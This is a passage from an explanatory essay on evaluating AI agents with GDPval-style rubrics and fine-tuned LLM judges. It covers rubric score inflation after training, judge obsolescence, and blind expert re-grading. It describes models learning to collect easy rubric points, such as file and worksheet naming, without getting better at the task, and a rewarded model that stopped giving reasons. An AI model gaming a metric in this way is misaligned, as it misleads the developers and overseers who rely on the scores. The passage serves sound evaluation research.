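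Rubric scores are harder to interpret after a model has been trained on the rubric. One of GDPval's published rubrics, for an auditing task, gives 2 points for an Excel file called "Sample", 2 for a worksheet with a specified name and 1 for naming the first worksheet "Sample". These add up to 5 points, the same as for overall formatting and style. A model could learn to earn those first 5 points every time without getting better at auditing.

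*Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) measures the effect of fine-tuning with these rubrics by the rubric score instead of by how often the agents' work beat or tied with the professionals'. A higher rubric score shows that the fine-tuned agents met more of the listed criteria, but not that a professional would prefer their work. OpenAI also trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to do better on GDPval and reported an improvement, so developers are already optimising for this kind of benchmark.

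Some evidence suggests that training for a score can damage qualities the score leaves out. When Mule and colleagues rewarded a small model for predicting research results correctly, one version stopped giving reasons. None of these studies measures how far a judge's scores diverge from experts' scores during training on creative or design work, so the size of the problem there is unclear.

The judge may also become outdated even if no one trains a model against it. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) examine whether a judge trained on older models' answers can still grade newer models' answers.

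In either case, experts need to grade a fresh random sample of the new model's answers, preferably to questions not used in the training. They shouldn't see the judge's scores, which could influence their own. If the gap between judge and experts has grown from 1.1 points to 1.7, the tester can update the correction. If the correlation has also fallen, the next round will need more expert grades to reach the same precision.
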